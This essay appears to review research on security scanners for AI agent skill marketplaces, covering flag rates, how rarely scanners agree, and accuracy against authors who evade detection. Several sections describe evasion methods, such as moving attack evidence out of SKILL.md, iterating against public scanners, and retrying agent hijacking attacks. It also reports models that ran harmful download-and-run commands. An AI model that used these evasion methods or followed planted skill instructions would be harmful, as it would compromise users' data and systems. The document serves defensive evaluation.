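In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues collected the security reports that marketplaces attach to their skills. These reports marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces use different scanners, which probably accounts for much of the gap. When the researchers ran Cisco's skill-scanner on two of the marketplaces, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh.

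The table shows how much the rate on ClawHub alone depends on the scanner and on what counts as a flag.

| Scanner | Study | What counts as a flag | Share of ClawHub skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | "Fail" | 41.9% |
| VirusTotal | Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | "Fail" | 36.2% |
| skill-scanner | Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | "Fail" | 16.7% |
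| SkillSpector | Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | Suspicious or malicious | 48.7% |
| VirusTotal | Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | Suspicious or malicious | 7.7% |
| ClawHub's fixed rules | Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | Suspicious or malicious | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | Yang and colleagues, 2026 | "Do not install" | 45.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yang and colleagues, 2026 | High or critical finding | 28.0% |

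The share of skills VirusTotal flagged fell from 36.2% to 7.7% in under three months, while the number of skills roughly quadrupled. If all 4,421 skills it flagged in March had stayed flagged, it would have flagged only about 800 of the roughly 50,000 new ones. The skills probably didn't improve that suddenly. ClawHub may have removed many of the flagged skills, or either service may have changed how it assigns the status.

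Yang and colleagues obtained usable SkillSpector reports for 84,560 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector reported at least one problem of low severity or above in 91.4% of them and advised against installing 45.8%, or about 38,700. No published estimate of the share of malicious skills is high enough for most of those 38,700 to be malicious. Even if 12% of ClawHub skills were malicious, as in Koi's first count, and SkillSpector caught every attack, only about a quarter of its "do not install" verdicts would be correct, and it would have advised against 38% of the skills that were not malicious.

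That is well above the 7.0% to 22.2% of benign skills that SkillSpector blocked in Yang and colleagues' labelled test. Ordinary marketplace skills may be harder for scanners to recognise as safe than the benign skills in test sets. ClawHub may also run SkillSpector with a different model or version.

### Three scanners that seldom agree

Koc and colleagues measured how often VirusTotal, ClawHub's fixed rules and SkillSpector agreed on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills (52.8%), but all three flagged only 468 (0.69%). Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

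Two scanners will agree on some skills by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The fixed rules and SkillSpector had the highest kappa of any pair. They gave the same result, flagged or not flagged, on 55.1% of skills. The rules flagged 6.6% of skills and SkillSpector flagged 48.7%, so they would agree on 51.1% if each flagged skills at random at its own rate. Kappa is therefore (0.551 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or 0.082, only slightly better than chance. The other two pairs scored 0.054 and 0.045.

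SkillSpector and the fixed rules agreed somewhat more than their kappa of 0.082 suggests. SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills as the rules, so most of its flags could not have a match. Even if it had flagged every skill that the rules flagged, kappa would have been only about 0.14. It flagged 79% of those skills, compared with 49% of all skills. VirusTotal and the fixed rules disagreed more clearly. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so their kappa could have reached about 0.91, but they flagged only 586 of the same skills and their kappa was 0.054.

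Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on skills.sh, where they compared the marketplace's three scanners with skill-scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based analyser. Of the 27,111 skills that all five had examined, at least one flagged 8,402 (31%), but all five flagged only 33. Blocking only the skills that every scanner flagged would remove almost nothing, while blocking those that any scanner flagged would remove about 31% of the catalogue on skills.sh and 53% on ClawHub.

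### ClawScan's verdicts and its confidence

ClawHub takes its final verdict from ClawScan, an LLM-based review. Koc and colleagues recorded how often each scanner flagged skills in each of ClawScan's three groups.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by fixed rules | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 32.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 63.4% |
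| Suspicious | 25,504 | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 6.8% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged a smaller share of the malicious skills than of the clean ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this to what each tool inspects. VirusTotal's antivirus engines look for known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector looks at a skill's instructions and declared powers. The researchers conclude that the scanners complement one another and that a marketplace should not rely on just one. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a study of software-engineering skills on ClawHub, found that concerns such as overbroad instructions or unclear permissions were more common among skills that only SkillSpector had flagged, which is consistent with this explanation.

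Missing results may also help explain the 6.8%. Koc and colleagues count a missing result as "not flagged", and 1,247 skills in the dataset had no usable SkillSpector result. Some of the 206 malicious skills could be among them, in which case SkillSpector never finished scanning those skills, rather than misjudging them.

The 72.8% for VirusTotal is not a recall figure either, because ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it reaches a verdict and may have classified a skill as malicious because VirusTotal flagged it. Koc and colleagues also warn that SkillSpector and ClawScan, which both use language models, may agree because they share the same biases. This could inflate the 75.3% for suspicious skills, but it would not exaggerate the disagreement between scanners, which is why Koc and colleagues base their argument on disagreement.

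All six authors work for OpenClaw, which runs ClawHub, or for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They write that the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners, and OpenClaw adds that it shows the need for an LLM judge like ClawScan. These conclusions suit both organisations, but the disagreement alone can't establish them, because three inaccurate scanners would also disagree.

ClawScan's labels also differ from those in most tests. It labeled one browser-automation skill malicious for openly promoting ways around bot detection, although the person installing it might not be a victim. It labeled a remote control for Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, suspicious because it could also take commands through a Telegram channel that it did not properly disclose. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's maximum risk score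 of 100, but ClawScan passed it because the skill disclosed what it did.

ClawScan reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, medium in 12.5% and low in 0.4%. At least 65% of the "suspicious" verdicts must have come with high confidence, because there were more high-confidence verdicts than clean and malicious verdicts combined. "Suspicious" means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it, so high confidence in that verdict is a much weaker claim than high confidence that the skill is harmful.

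Outsiders can't yet check whether that confidence is justified. The dataset includes skills that people have verified as malicious, but Koc and colleagues withheld the human labels from the first release.

### Checking live verdicts by hand

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) supplies some of the missing labels. Xiong and Zhang collected ClawHub's published results from an LLM-based scanner, a static scanner and VirusTotal, and recovered the exact files for 276 skills from a March 2026 archive. Two reviewers, with five and seven years of experience, read a sample of 180 without seeing the scan results and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 69 of the 180 raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a broader test than malice.

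Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample to represent all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

These rates imply that about 39% of the skills deserved a flag, so a warning from VirusTotal raised the chance that a skill deserved one only from 39% to 51%. Even when all three scanners found nothing, the reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills.

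The figures also allow a rough test of whether the scanners complement one another. About 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag, and the LLM-based scanner caught about 65 of them. Also flagging every skill that either of the other two scanners flagged would have caught four or five more, but added about 20 false alarms. That is a poor trade-off, but the test did not suit VirusTotal, because ClawHub had probably already removed many skills with known malware and the reviewers were mostly looking for other problems. The sample also included only skills unchanged since March, so it may not represent the marketplace.

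In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured malicious intent and risky powers separately. They had a language model read 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP, and ran nearly all of them in a sandbox. Only 5.4% received a suspicious or malicious verdict, while 49.0% carried risk, for example because they could both reach private data and send it elsewhere. The 49.0% is close to SkillSpector's flag rate on ClawHub. A scanner that warns about risky powers will flag about half of a marketplace even if very few of the listings are malicious.

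Pandey and colleagues then read every file in 140 listings, chosen at random from those with a benign verdict, and found no missed threat. Few other studies have checked unflagged skills this way. The result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.1%, or roughly 125 missed threats among the 5,971 benign listings, which would be substantial compared with the 338 listings they flagged. They had not finished reviewing the flagged listings, so they report no precision. When they scanned 89 listings again, 84% got the same verdict.

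### Does repository context correct errors or hide attacks?

Holzbauer and colleagues report that only 0.52% of the skills that two scanners had both flagged remained suspicious after the context check described earlier. They left ClawHub out of that check because its skills have no GitHub project around them. The 0.52% therefore doesn't cover the ClawHub skills behind the 46.8% figure, which appears shortly before it in the abstract.

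Context can explain alarming commands, but a harmful skill in a respectable project can also pass. Holzbauer and colleagues added to this risk by counting a remaining skill as suspicious only if it fitted its project and the project itself looked suspicious. This rule could clear a skill because it fitted its project poorly, which ought to be a warning. About 4.2% of the skills scored poorly for fit and project maturity combined, and the researchers did not count them as suspicious on that ground alone.

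The model also saw only part of each project. To save money, Holzbauer and colleagues gave it up to 200 lines from the skill and the project's introductory document, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. They acknowledge that a careful attacker could make the documentation look benign and put the harmful part elsewhere.

A clean result from a context check can also go out of date. The researchers found seven abandoned repositories that strangers could have taken over, and marketplaces still directed users to them for 121 skills.

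A better test would run the context check on confirmed malicious skills and count how many it cleared. Until someone does that, the 0.52% shows how many warnings the check dismisses but leaves unknown how many of those dismissals are correct. At about $24 for 3,000 skills, the check is still a cheap way to decide which warnings a person should read first.

### Users who scanned their own skills

Some users have read every serious warning about the skills they use. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes an audit at Workloft, which runs a fleet of AI agents. Alfred and Bob applied SkillSpector's fixed rules, without an LLM, to 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, some already in use and others available in a plugin catalogue.

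The scan produced 276 high or critical findings, excluding 5,174 from a single rule that repeatedly matched software libraries bundled with two plugins. Alfred and Bob read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were real weaknesses or deliberately broad settings, and the other 269 (97.5%) were false alarms.

They also planted ten malicious skills. Blocking anything with a high or critical finding would have stopped nine of them, but also 41 of the 107 benign items (38%). SkillSpector's own block rule, which uses the total score, would have stopped only six of the ten. Ten examples are too few for a reliable recall figure, and the first rule's true detection rate for similar attacks could plausibly be as low as 55%. Alfred and Bob's advice to treat a block as a request for human review, not as a rejection, seems right for a rule that stops more than a third of harmless items.

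Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, reports that in an earlier Workloft audit, SkillSpector advised against 15 skills, almost all of them official plugins from the agent's own vendor. Automatic blocking could have disabled these plugins, including the one for creating new skills.

Aguirre, in *AI Agent Skills*, describes a larger audit by the security company Safety. Its scanner flagged 67 of 238 popular entries on ClawHub and skills.sh, and Aguirre confirmed none as malicious. Popular skills are a favourable sample, since many people have already used them. The result also depends on Aguirre's judgement about dual-use tools. One flagged collection, with 4,517 installs, gave agents step-by-step instructions for breaking into systems. Aguirre judged it dangerous but not malicious, because the author was open about its purpose and it did not target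 the user. Pandey and colleagues, however, count openly published attack tools as threats, and such tools make up about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat in their study.

### What so many warnings do to attention

At ten minutes each, reviewing the 38,700 ClawHub skills that SkillSpector advised against would take one person about 6,450 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Users leave little feedback that could help. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.9% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

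Research on other security warnings suggests that users may ignore a warning label on a skill's page. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown during chatbot conversations, cites evidence that users notice and obey repeated warnings less and less. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which studied 303 people using AI agents, cites similar evidence that users often disregard static notices. Such a label is a static notice, but neither study measured whether people install a skill after a marketplace warns them about it.

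Scan reports can help people who have time to study them. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), students inspected a skill themselves and then compared their notes with a scanner's output. Ten respondents said the scanner had added something, such as an exact line reference or a risk they had missed. However, these students had a worksheet and an instructor, unlike someone who wants to install a skill right away.

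Operators can reduce the number of warnings that people see. Workloft's nightly scan alerts people only to findings that nobody has reviewed, so they review each false alarm only once. ClawHub leaves the final verdict to ClawScan, which still rated 38% of skills suspicious or malicious in the May snapshot.

False alarms can also have worse consequences for authors than a warning label. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub may act automatically against a publisher's account if a new scan after a warning period still puts the publisher above a set threshold. Lower-confidence signals don't trigger this, and publishers can appeal. An author's account may therefore depend on how accurate ClawHub's confidence levels are, and outsiders have no human labels to test them against.

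## Accuracy when authors try to avoid detection

Researchers choose the skills in a test set before they run a scanner and don't revise them in response to the results. Someone who writes a malicious skill can keep revising it until a version passes. Recall on a fixed test set is therefore an upper estimate of recall against authors who try to avoid detection.

### Average and adversarial accuracy

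Average accuracy is how often a scanner is right about the skills in a particular collection. Adversarial accuracy is how often it is right when each attacker picks the working version of an attack that the scanner is most likely to miss. Attackers can always keep the original version, so adversarial recall cannot exceed average recall on the same set of attacks. However, a test set of unusually difficult attacks could still underestimate recall in a marketplace where most attackers are clumsy.

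Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and each attacker writes five versions of one. If the scanner's results on those versions are independent, 41% of attackers will have at least one version that passes (1 − 0.9⁵). With 20 versions, 88% will. Real versions of one attack have a lot in common, so these shares could be much lower. A scanner with 90% average recall could be one that detects something the attack cannot do without, which might catch all 20 versions, or one that depends on incidental details, which might miss most of them.

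Honest authors also adapt to scanners. NVIDIA advises developers to scan their skills and deal with serious findings before release, which can prevent false alarms when a marketplace later scans them. But if honest and malicious authors both revise their skills until the scan is clean, a clean report becomes less useful for telling them apart.

### Authors can run the scanner first

The six scanners that Yang and colleagues studied in detail have public code, so an author can run them privately, as often as necessary, before submitting anything. A scanner with fixed rules gives the author the same result as the marketplace if both use the same version and settings. If the scanner uses a language model, its result is less certain to match the marketplace's, but one scan costs between a small fraction of a cent and about 55 cents at the prices given earlier.

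In June 2026, the security company AIR said that a harmless demonstration skill it had built passed every scanner it tried (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*), but this is the vendor's own account.

Keeping a scanner secret would make it harder for authors to test their skills against it privately, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding its mistakes. Yang and colleagues left out the commercial services on skills.sh for that reason. If a marketplace publishes its scan reports, an author can still upload a skill and read the result, but unlike a private scan, the upload leaves a record that the marketplace can investigate.

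Huang and colleagues released SkillScreen, their small trained classifier, along with its scores for individual skills. They acknowledged that attackers could use both to look for weaknesses, but judged that releasing them would help defenders more, partly because the most damaging change they had tested required no access to the model.

### Tests with fixed rewrites

The simplest way to test whether a scanner resists evasion is to change malicious skills once, in a way chosen in advance, and scan them again. The testers don't use the scanner's results to improve the changes. This can reveal a weakness, but a good result doesn't show how well the scanner would detect skills from an attacker who kept trying.

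Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 malicious skills from SkillScreen's main test in two ways. One rewrite paraphrased the prose, and the other left the evidence of the attack out of SKILL.md, the only file that SkillScreen reads. The table shows average recall for four trained versions of SkillScreen, at its default threshold and at the lower threshold meant to catch 99% of attacks.

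| Skills scanned | Recall at default threshold | Recall at lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrased | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Evidence no longer in SKILL.md | 67.5% | 87.0% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so SkillScreen was not just recognising particular sentences. Without the evidence in SKILL.md, it missed 32.5% of the 200 malicious skills at the default threshold, up from 3.4%. If every attacker kept such evidence out of SKILL.md, a skill that SkillScreen passed would be almost ten times as likely to be malicious. At the lower threshold, SkillScreen missed fewer of the altered skills but raised many more false alarms.

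The version of SkillScreen that reads the whole package might do better, but Huang and colleagues did not run it on the rewritten skills. They also did not rewrite any benign skills, so the test does not show whether similar changes would affect false alarms.

*MMSKILLRISK* (2026) tested five scanners on 28 clean skill packages and 36 compromised versions of them. The harmful instructions were outside the text and code that these scanners mainly inspect. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, agents using the compromised packages carried out the harmful instruction in 43.1% of test cases, with rates ranging from 12.0% to 81.5% depending on the combination.

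| Scanner, default settings | Clean packages flagged (of 28) | Compromised packages flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco skill-scanner | 1 (3.6%) | 1 (2.8%) |
| SkillFortify | 2 (7.1%) | 2 (5.6%) |
| GoPlus AgentGuard | 3 (10.7%) | 3 (8.3%) |
| AgentVerus Scanner | 3 (10.7%) | 3 (8.3%) |
| ClawGuard Auditor | 4 (14.3%) | 4 (11.1%) |

The paper gives only percentages, but they imply that each scanner flagged as many clean packages as compromised ones. The researchers also compared the alerts by hand and found that most concerned material already present in the clean versions. Even the highest recall, 11.1%, overstates detection, because a scanner that raises the same alert with and without the attack has not detected it. The default settings may have put some scanners at a disadvantage; skill-scanner, for example, ran without its language model.

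In a broader comparison, *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested existing scanners and its own system of the same name on four sets of altered malicious skills, along with clean ones. The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate. For comparison, the first results column is from MalSkillBench, whose skills the study did not alter.

| Scanner | MalSkillBench | Altered set 1 | Altered set 2 | Altered set 3 | Altered set 4 |
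|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner, rules | 45% / 13% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| skill-scanner with LLM | 96% / 39% | 70% / 8% | 76% / 20% | 98% / 20% | 28% / 28% |
| SkillSpector, rules | 47% / 21% | 0% / 27% | 24% / 26% | 0% / 26% | 100% / 80% |
| SkillSpector with LLM | 53% / 21% | 33% / 34% | 49% / 33% | 25% / 35% | 100% / 93% |
| skill-vetter in OpenClaw | 99% / 4% | 3% / 14% | 22% / 31% | 0% / 32% | 0% / 0% |
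| SkillSentry | 95% / 2% | 98% / 7% | 100% / 18% | 100% / 8% | 76% / 0% |

Skill-vetter, which was nearly perfect on MalSkillBench, flagged clean skills more often than malicious ones in three of the altered sets and flagged nothing in the fourth. Skill-scanner with a language model performed much better on the first three sets but no better than chance on the fourth. SkillSpector caught every attack in that set only because it flagged nearly everything.

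Evasion explains only part of the fall from the MalSkillBench column, because the altered sets also contain different attacks. Skill-vetter's recall also fell sharply on SkillSafetyBench, where nobody had rewritten the skills to avoid it. SkillScreen's test isolates the effect of evasion better because it compares the same 200 skills before and after rewriting.

Li and colleagues report that SkillSentry averaged an F1 of 0.93 across the four altered sets, compared with 0.80 for "the strongest baselines". The 0.80 is the average of the highest competing score on each set. The best single competitor, skill-scanner with a language model, averaged only 0.71. However, the changes were not designed to defeat SkillSentry, which runs each skill as well as reading it. An attacker who knew how SkillSentry worked might find a different weakness.

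### Tests in which the attacker adapts

In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the scanner responds and tries again. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a test that started with 20 malicious skills that two static scanners had both caught. An automated attacker then used the scanners' results to revise the skills in rounds. OpenClaw Skill Scanner, a third-party tool, caught none after the first round, and Aguara caught none after the second.

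Both scanners had detected most of the malicious skills in the fixed test, which used 50 malicious and 50 benign skills. OpenClaw Skill Scanner had a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 12%, and Aguara had 64% and 14%. The adaptive test used only 20 skills, so a measured recall of zero is compatible with a true recall of up to about 15%, but even that would be a huge fall from the initial 100%.

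Lan and Xiao's own system, which judges skills by running them, caught 19 or 20 of the 20 skills in every round. This is some evidence that the revised skills were still malicious. It is weaker evidence that the system can resist an adaptive attacker. The attacker was adapting to the two static scanners, so the test of Lan and Xiao's system was closer to a test against a fixed rewrite.

Yu and colleagues tested their own detector, LatentTriad, against adaptive attacks. The detector looks for signs of danger in a language model's internal activity. After seven rounds of feedback, they had valid rewrites of 17 attacks that the detector had initially blocked, nine with one model and eight with another. One of the 17 got through. This is encouraging, but a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a true attack success rate of nearly 30%.

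They also simulated an attacker with full access to the model's internals. These attacks succeeded only 11.0% of the time on one model, but LatentTriad also flagged 32% to 41% of the benign skills in this test before the rewriting and 49% to 80% after it. A detector that flags about half or more of benign skills will stop many attacks even if it can't distinguish them from benign ones.

Attacks adapted to their target also succeed more often than fixed ones in tests of AI agents themselves. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. A red team then developed attacks for this model on one group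 of tasks and tried them on others, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is old and the test did not involve a scanner, but a developer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. Repetition could help an attacker get past scanners whose verdicts vary between runs. If a scanner flags a malicious skill in 70% of independent runs, the chance that at least one of three runs passes it is 66%. A marketplace can reduce this advantage by continuing to block a skill it has already blocked, even if a new scan passes it.

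### Why an imperfect scanner may still help

Many attackers may never adapt. Nearly all the malicious skills in Koi's first count on ClawHub seemed to come from one campaign that reused the same trick. A simple rule can stop most of a campaign like that once somebody has recognised it. If a share a of malicious skills comes from authors who adapt, then:

overall recall = (1 − a) × recall on ordinary attacks + a × recall on adapted attacks

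At its default threshold, SkillScreen's recall is 96.6% on unadapted malicious skills and 67.5% on adapted ones. Its overall recall would be 93.7% if a tenth of malicious skills were adapted and 82.1% if half were. But the share may not rise gradually, because when one campaign supplies nearly all the malicious skills in a marketplace, recall can drop sharply as soon as the group behind it changes its approach.

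Scanners may also deter attackers by making attacks harder and riskier. The attacker has to keep the skill working, get it past every scanner the marketplace uses, and risk losing an account if an attempt fails. Against SkillScreen, though, Huang and colleagues spent only $2.61 in extra computing to produce all 400 rewritten skills, or less than a cent each. Getting past several different scanners at once could cost much more, since a change that gets past one might trigger another, but none of these tests measured that.

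Developers can update scanners too, as Yang and colleagues did by revising skill-vetter's instructions. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates this process for a filter that checks the text an agent receives as it works. When an attack gets past the filter, a language model proposes a new defence, and a separate program checks it against known attacks and harmless examples before adding it. The original filter remained vulnerable to new kinds of attack, but the updates substantially reduced those attacks' success in three agent environments.

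This supports the argument for updates, although the filter is not a skill scanner. It also shows the limits of updates, because the system first needs an example of a successful attack, and Liang and colleagues do not guarantee protection against future ones. An attacker can download an updated scanner as easily as the old one. But an update still gives a marketplace another chance to catch skills it has already approved, if it scans them again.

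### Evidence that would test these claims

Developers of new detectors ran most of the scanner tests described above, and they had an interest in showing that their own system resisted evasion better than its competitors. Independent teams could run adaptive tests in which every scanner faces attackers with the same number of attempts and the same access to code and results. They would need to confirm that each revised skill still causes harm, since passing a skill that no longer causes harm is not an error. They should also make comparable changes to benign skills, because otherwise a scanner could appear robust simply by flagging anything unusual.

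One round of testing would not be enough, because both scanners and attacks change. Repeating the test after each major update, with both old and new attacks, would show whether updates give lasting protection or only stop the attacks that prompted them. CAISI's work offers a model, since its red team developed attacks on one set of tasks and measured their success on another, and CAISI returned to agent hijacking a year later. CAISI also describes competitions to develop new attacks as a way to assess the security of AI systems, and marketplaces could sponsor similar ones for scanners.

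Testing whether scanners deter attackers requires evidence from live marketplaces. If scanners find fewer malicious skills, attackers may have given up or become better at hiding. Human review of randomly chosen skills that passed the scan, like Pandey and colleagues' check of 140 listings, could help to distinguish the two. Reviewers would have to repeat the check to see whether evasion was becoming more common, because a single check shows only how many attacks got through at one time.

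## Whether a written procedure can be audited at all

Better rules, models and training data could prevent many of the errors described so far. But several recent papers argue that some errors would remain no matter how good scanners became, because a skill's text does not fully determine the harm it does. If they are right, no marketplace can guarantee that it will catch every malicious skill, though it might still be able to guarantee something weaker.

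### The effect depends on the agent

An ordinary script does much the same thing on any computer if the input is the same. A sentence in SKILL.md does nothing until an agent reads it, and its effect then depends on the model, its tools, the user's request and the files on the computer.

Lan and Xiao give the example of a skill that organises files. One of its rules selects every JSON file and sends them away for review. This may be harmless in a folder of exported charts, but if the folder contains auth.json, a file of login details, the rule leaks those details. Someone who reads only the skill can't know which folder a user will choose.

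The model matters too. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026; not the Wang team that built MaliciousSkillBench) explicitly asked nine models to download and run a program. Each model got the request nine times, each time with one of three pairs of skills installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both the download and run commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The other six models had no tools, so the researchers judged their written replies. Three of them complied fully every time, and another did so only once.

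An auditor can avoid part of this problem by assuming that the agent will follow every instruction. Lan and Xiao's system partly works this way. It labels a skill malicious if a test run exposes a harmful step, even if the agent refuses to carry it out. The verdict then depends less on how cautious a particular model is, but it still depends on the files and the task. An auditor who assumed the worst about those too would label almost any skill that sends files anywhere as malicious.

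### Honest and malicious skills request the same operations

K-Dense's scientific library includes a skill called research-lookup. Its setup instructions download and run a vendor's installer, and its script sends an API key to the service the key is for. A malicious skill might also download a program and send a key to a server. Truong-Le and colleagues report that their system wrongly classified research-lookup as malware, with a score of 92 out of 100.

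The system's report on the skill contained two contradictory findings. One described the installation command as benign, with 100% confidence, and the other treated the same kind of command as an attack, with 92% confidence. The sandbox run had produced a risk score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35. The system had detected the relevant operations but could not determine their purpose.

As with the CSV summariser, the answer depends on who controls the address and what users expect, and the skill's folder may not show either. But an auditor can look outside the folder to check who owns a web domain, what else the publisher has uploaded and whether the vendor's website gives the same installation command.

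Intent is also sometimes visible. When Yang and colleagues re-read skills that others had labelled malicious, they found the intent unclear in no more than about 15%. They may have misjudged some of the others, but without any evidence of intent they would have had to leave far more undecided.

### Changes after the scan

A scan covers one version of a skill, and its author can publish another version the next day. Software engineers already detect such changes with hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the content. SkillFortify, the scanner described in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, can record a SHA-256 hash of each skill, which the installer recalculates and compares with the original. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes that the agent's software also repeat the security analysis whenever it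 starts, and withhold its highest trust level from a skill if the results have changed.

A hash can't protect a user from a skill that fetches instructions or programs from a website, because it covers the link in the skill but not the page the link leads to. Bhardwaj lists skills that download harmful content after a scan among the attacks that SkillFortify can miss. An auditor can at least report that a skill depends on outside content that may change, but this would also be true of the many legitimate skills that download an installer.

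### Safe skills in unsafe combinations

An agent can leak private files if it has one skill installed that only reads them and another that only uses the network, even though neither skill can leak a file by itself.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) contains a proof that checking skills one at a time cannot rule out such combinations. The paper represents each skill by the set of things that its capabilities allow. For two skills A and B, the combined set is:

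combined set = set for A + set for B + arrangements that need capabilities from both

If everything in the combined set is safe, A and B are each safe, because their sets are parts of it. But A and B can both be safe while some of the extra arrangements are unsafe, and a scanner that examines A and B separately never checks those arrangements.

The proof does not show how often this happens. Wang, Qian and colleagues looked for risky pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They used text patterns to identify eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data, and defined ten combinations of these as dangerous. 651 of the skills had none of the dangerous combinations on their own. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of the pairs (22.25%) had at least one dangerous combination when the two skills' capabilities were pooled.

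Most of these warnings were false alarms. From a review of 200 of them, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of all the warnings were real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%), which would make roughly 4% of the pairs risky. The estimate depends on a single reviewer, who saw the opinions of two language models before deciding. In the most common category, reading files plus sending data, only 2 of the 20 warnings reviewed were real risks.

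The researchers also tested whether a risky pair of skills made models more likely to comply with a request to download and run a program. Six models complied in 11 of 18 trials with the risky pair installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills. The explicit request alone was enough, and the risky pair did not increase compliance. Many agents can already read files and use the network without any skills, so adding up the capabilities of installed skills may be a poor measure of what such an agent can do.

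Skills can also affect each other through the agent's decisions. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) gives the example of a security-audit skill whose output makes a later installation step seem justified. In a different task, the same two skills might not affect each other. A list of capabilities would not reveal this connection, and nobody could test every sequence of skills and tasks.

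A marketplace has too many combinations of skills to check easily. The 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub form about 3.6 billion pairs. But a user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, and Wang, Qian and colleagues' program can check a new skill against an entire installed set in under a millisecond. The check should therefore run on the user's computer. It will still raise many false alarms there unless someone improves the patterns.

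### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computer programs are hard to audit partly because no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953 for all properties except trivial ones, which either all programs have or none do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an AI agent uses only approved services.

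*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that checks even numbers one after another. If it ever finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, it performs a forbidden action. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Test runs of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture.

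A programmer could put a forbidden action at the end of any other computation in the same way. So a checker that was always right about such programs could determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

Pérez-Acle also proves that breaking a ban is easier to confirm than obeying it. An observer can confirm that a program breaks a ban by watching until it does. But no method can confirm the safety of every program that obeys the ban, because a program that has obeyed it so far may still break it later. If a program's output must not depend on a secret, no method can confirm every violation either, because an observer can't distinguish a program that has stopped from one that is merely slow.

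Useful checkers are still possible despite these results. A checker that is allowed to reject some safe programs can be right about every program it approves. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, for example, admits an extension only if it can prove that the extension is safe. Checking is also possible when the question is only what a program does within a time limit, because the checker can run the program for that long. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take about that long on some programs.

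Unsafe programs that pass a short test are also rare unless someone designs them to. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% of those with a clear status were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any program length. But seven checkers that took shortcuts each failed on a program written to defeat it.

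Rice's theorem partly carries over to skills. The text of a SKILL.md file, the model and the tools can together behave like a program, although the file by itself is not one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that the theorem extends to interactive agents, including those that act partly at random, provided that a computer could simulate the agent and its surroundings step by step. Since a skill can include any script, auditing every possible skill must also be at least as hard as auditing every possible script.

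Prose can also be ambiguous, a problem the theorem does not describe. A program has a definite meaning even if nobody can predict its result, but an instruction such as "send the report to the team" has no definite effect until a model decides who the team is.

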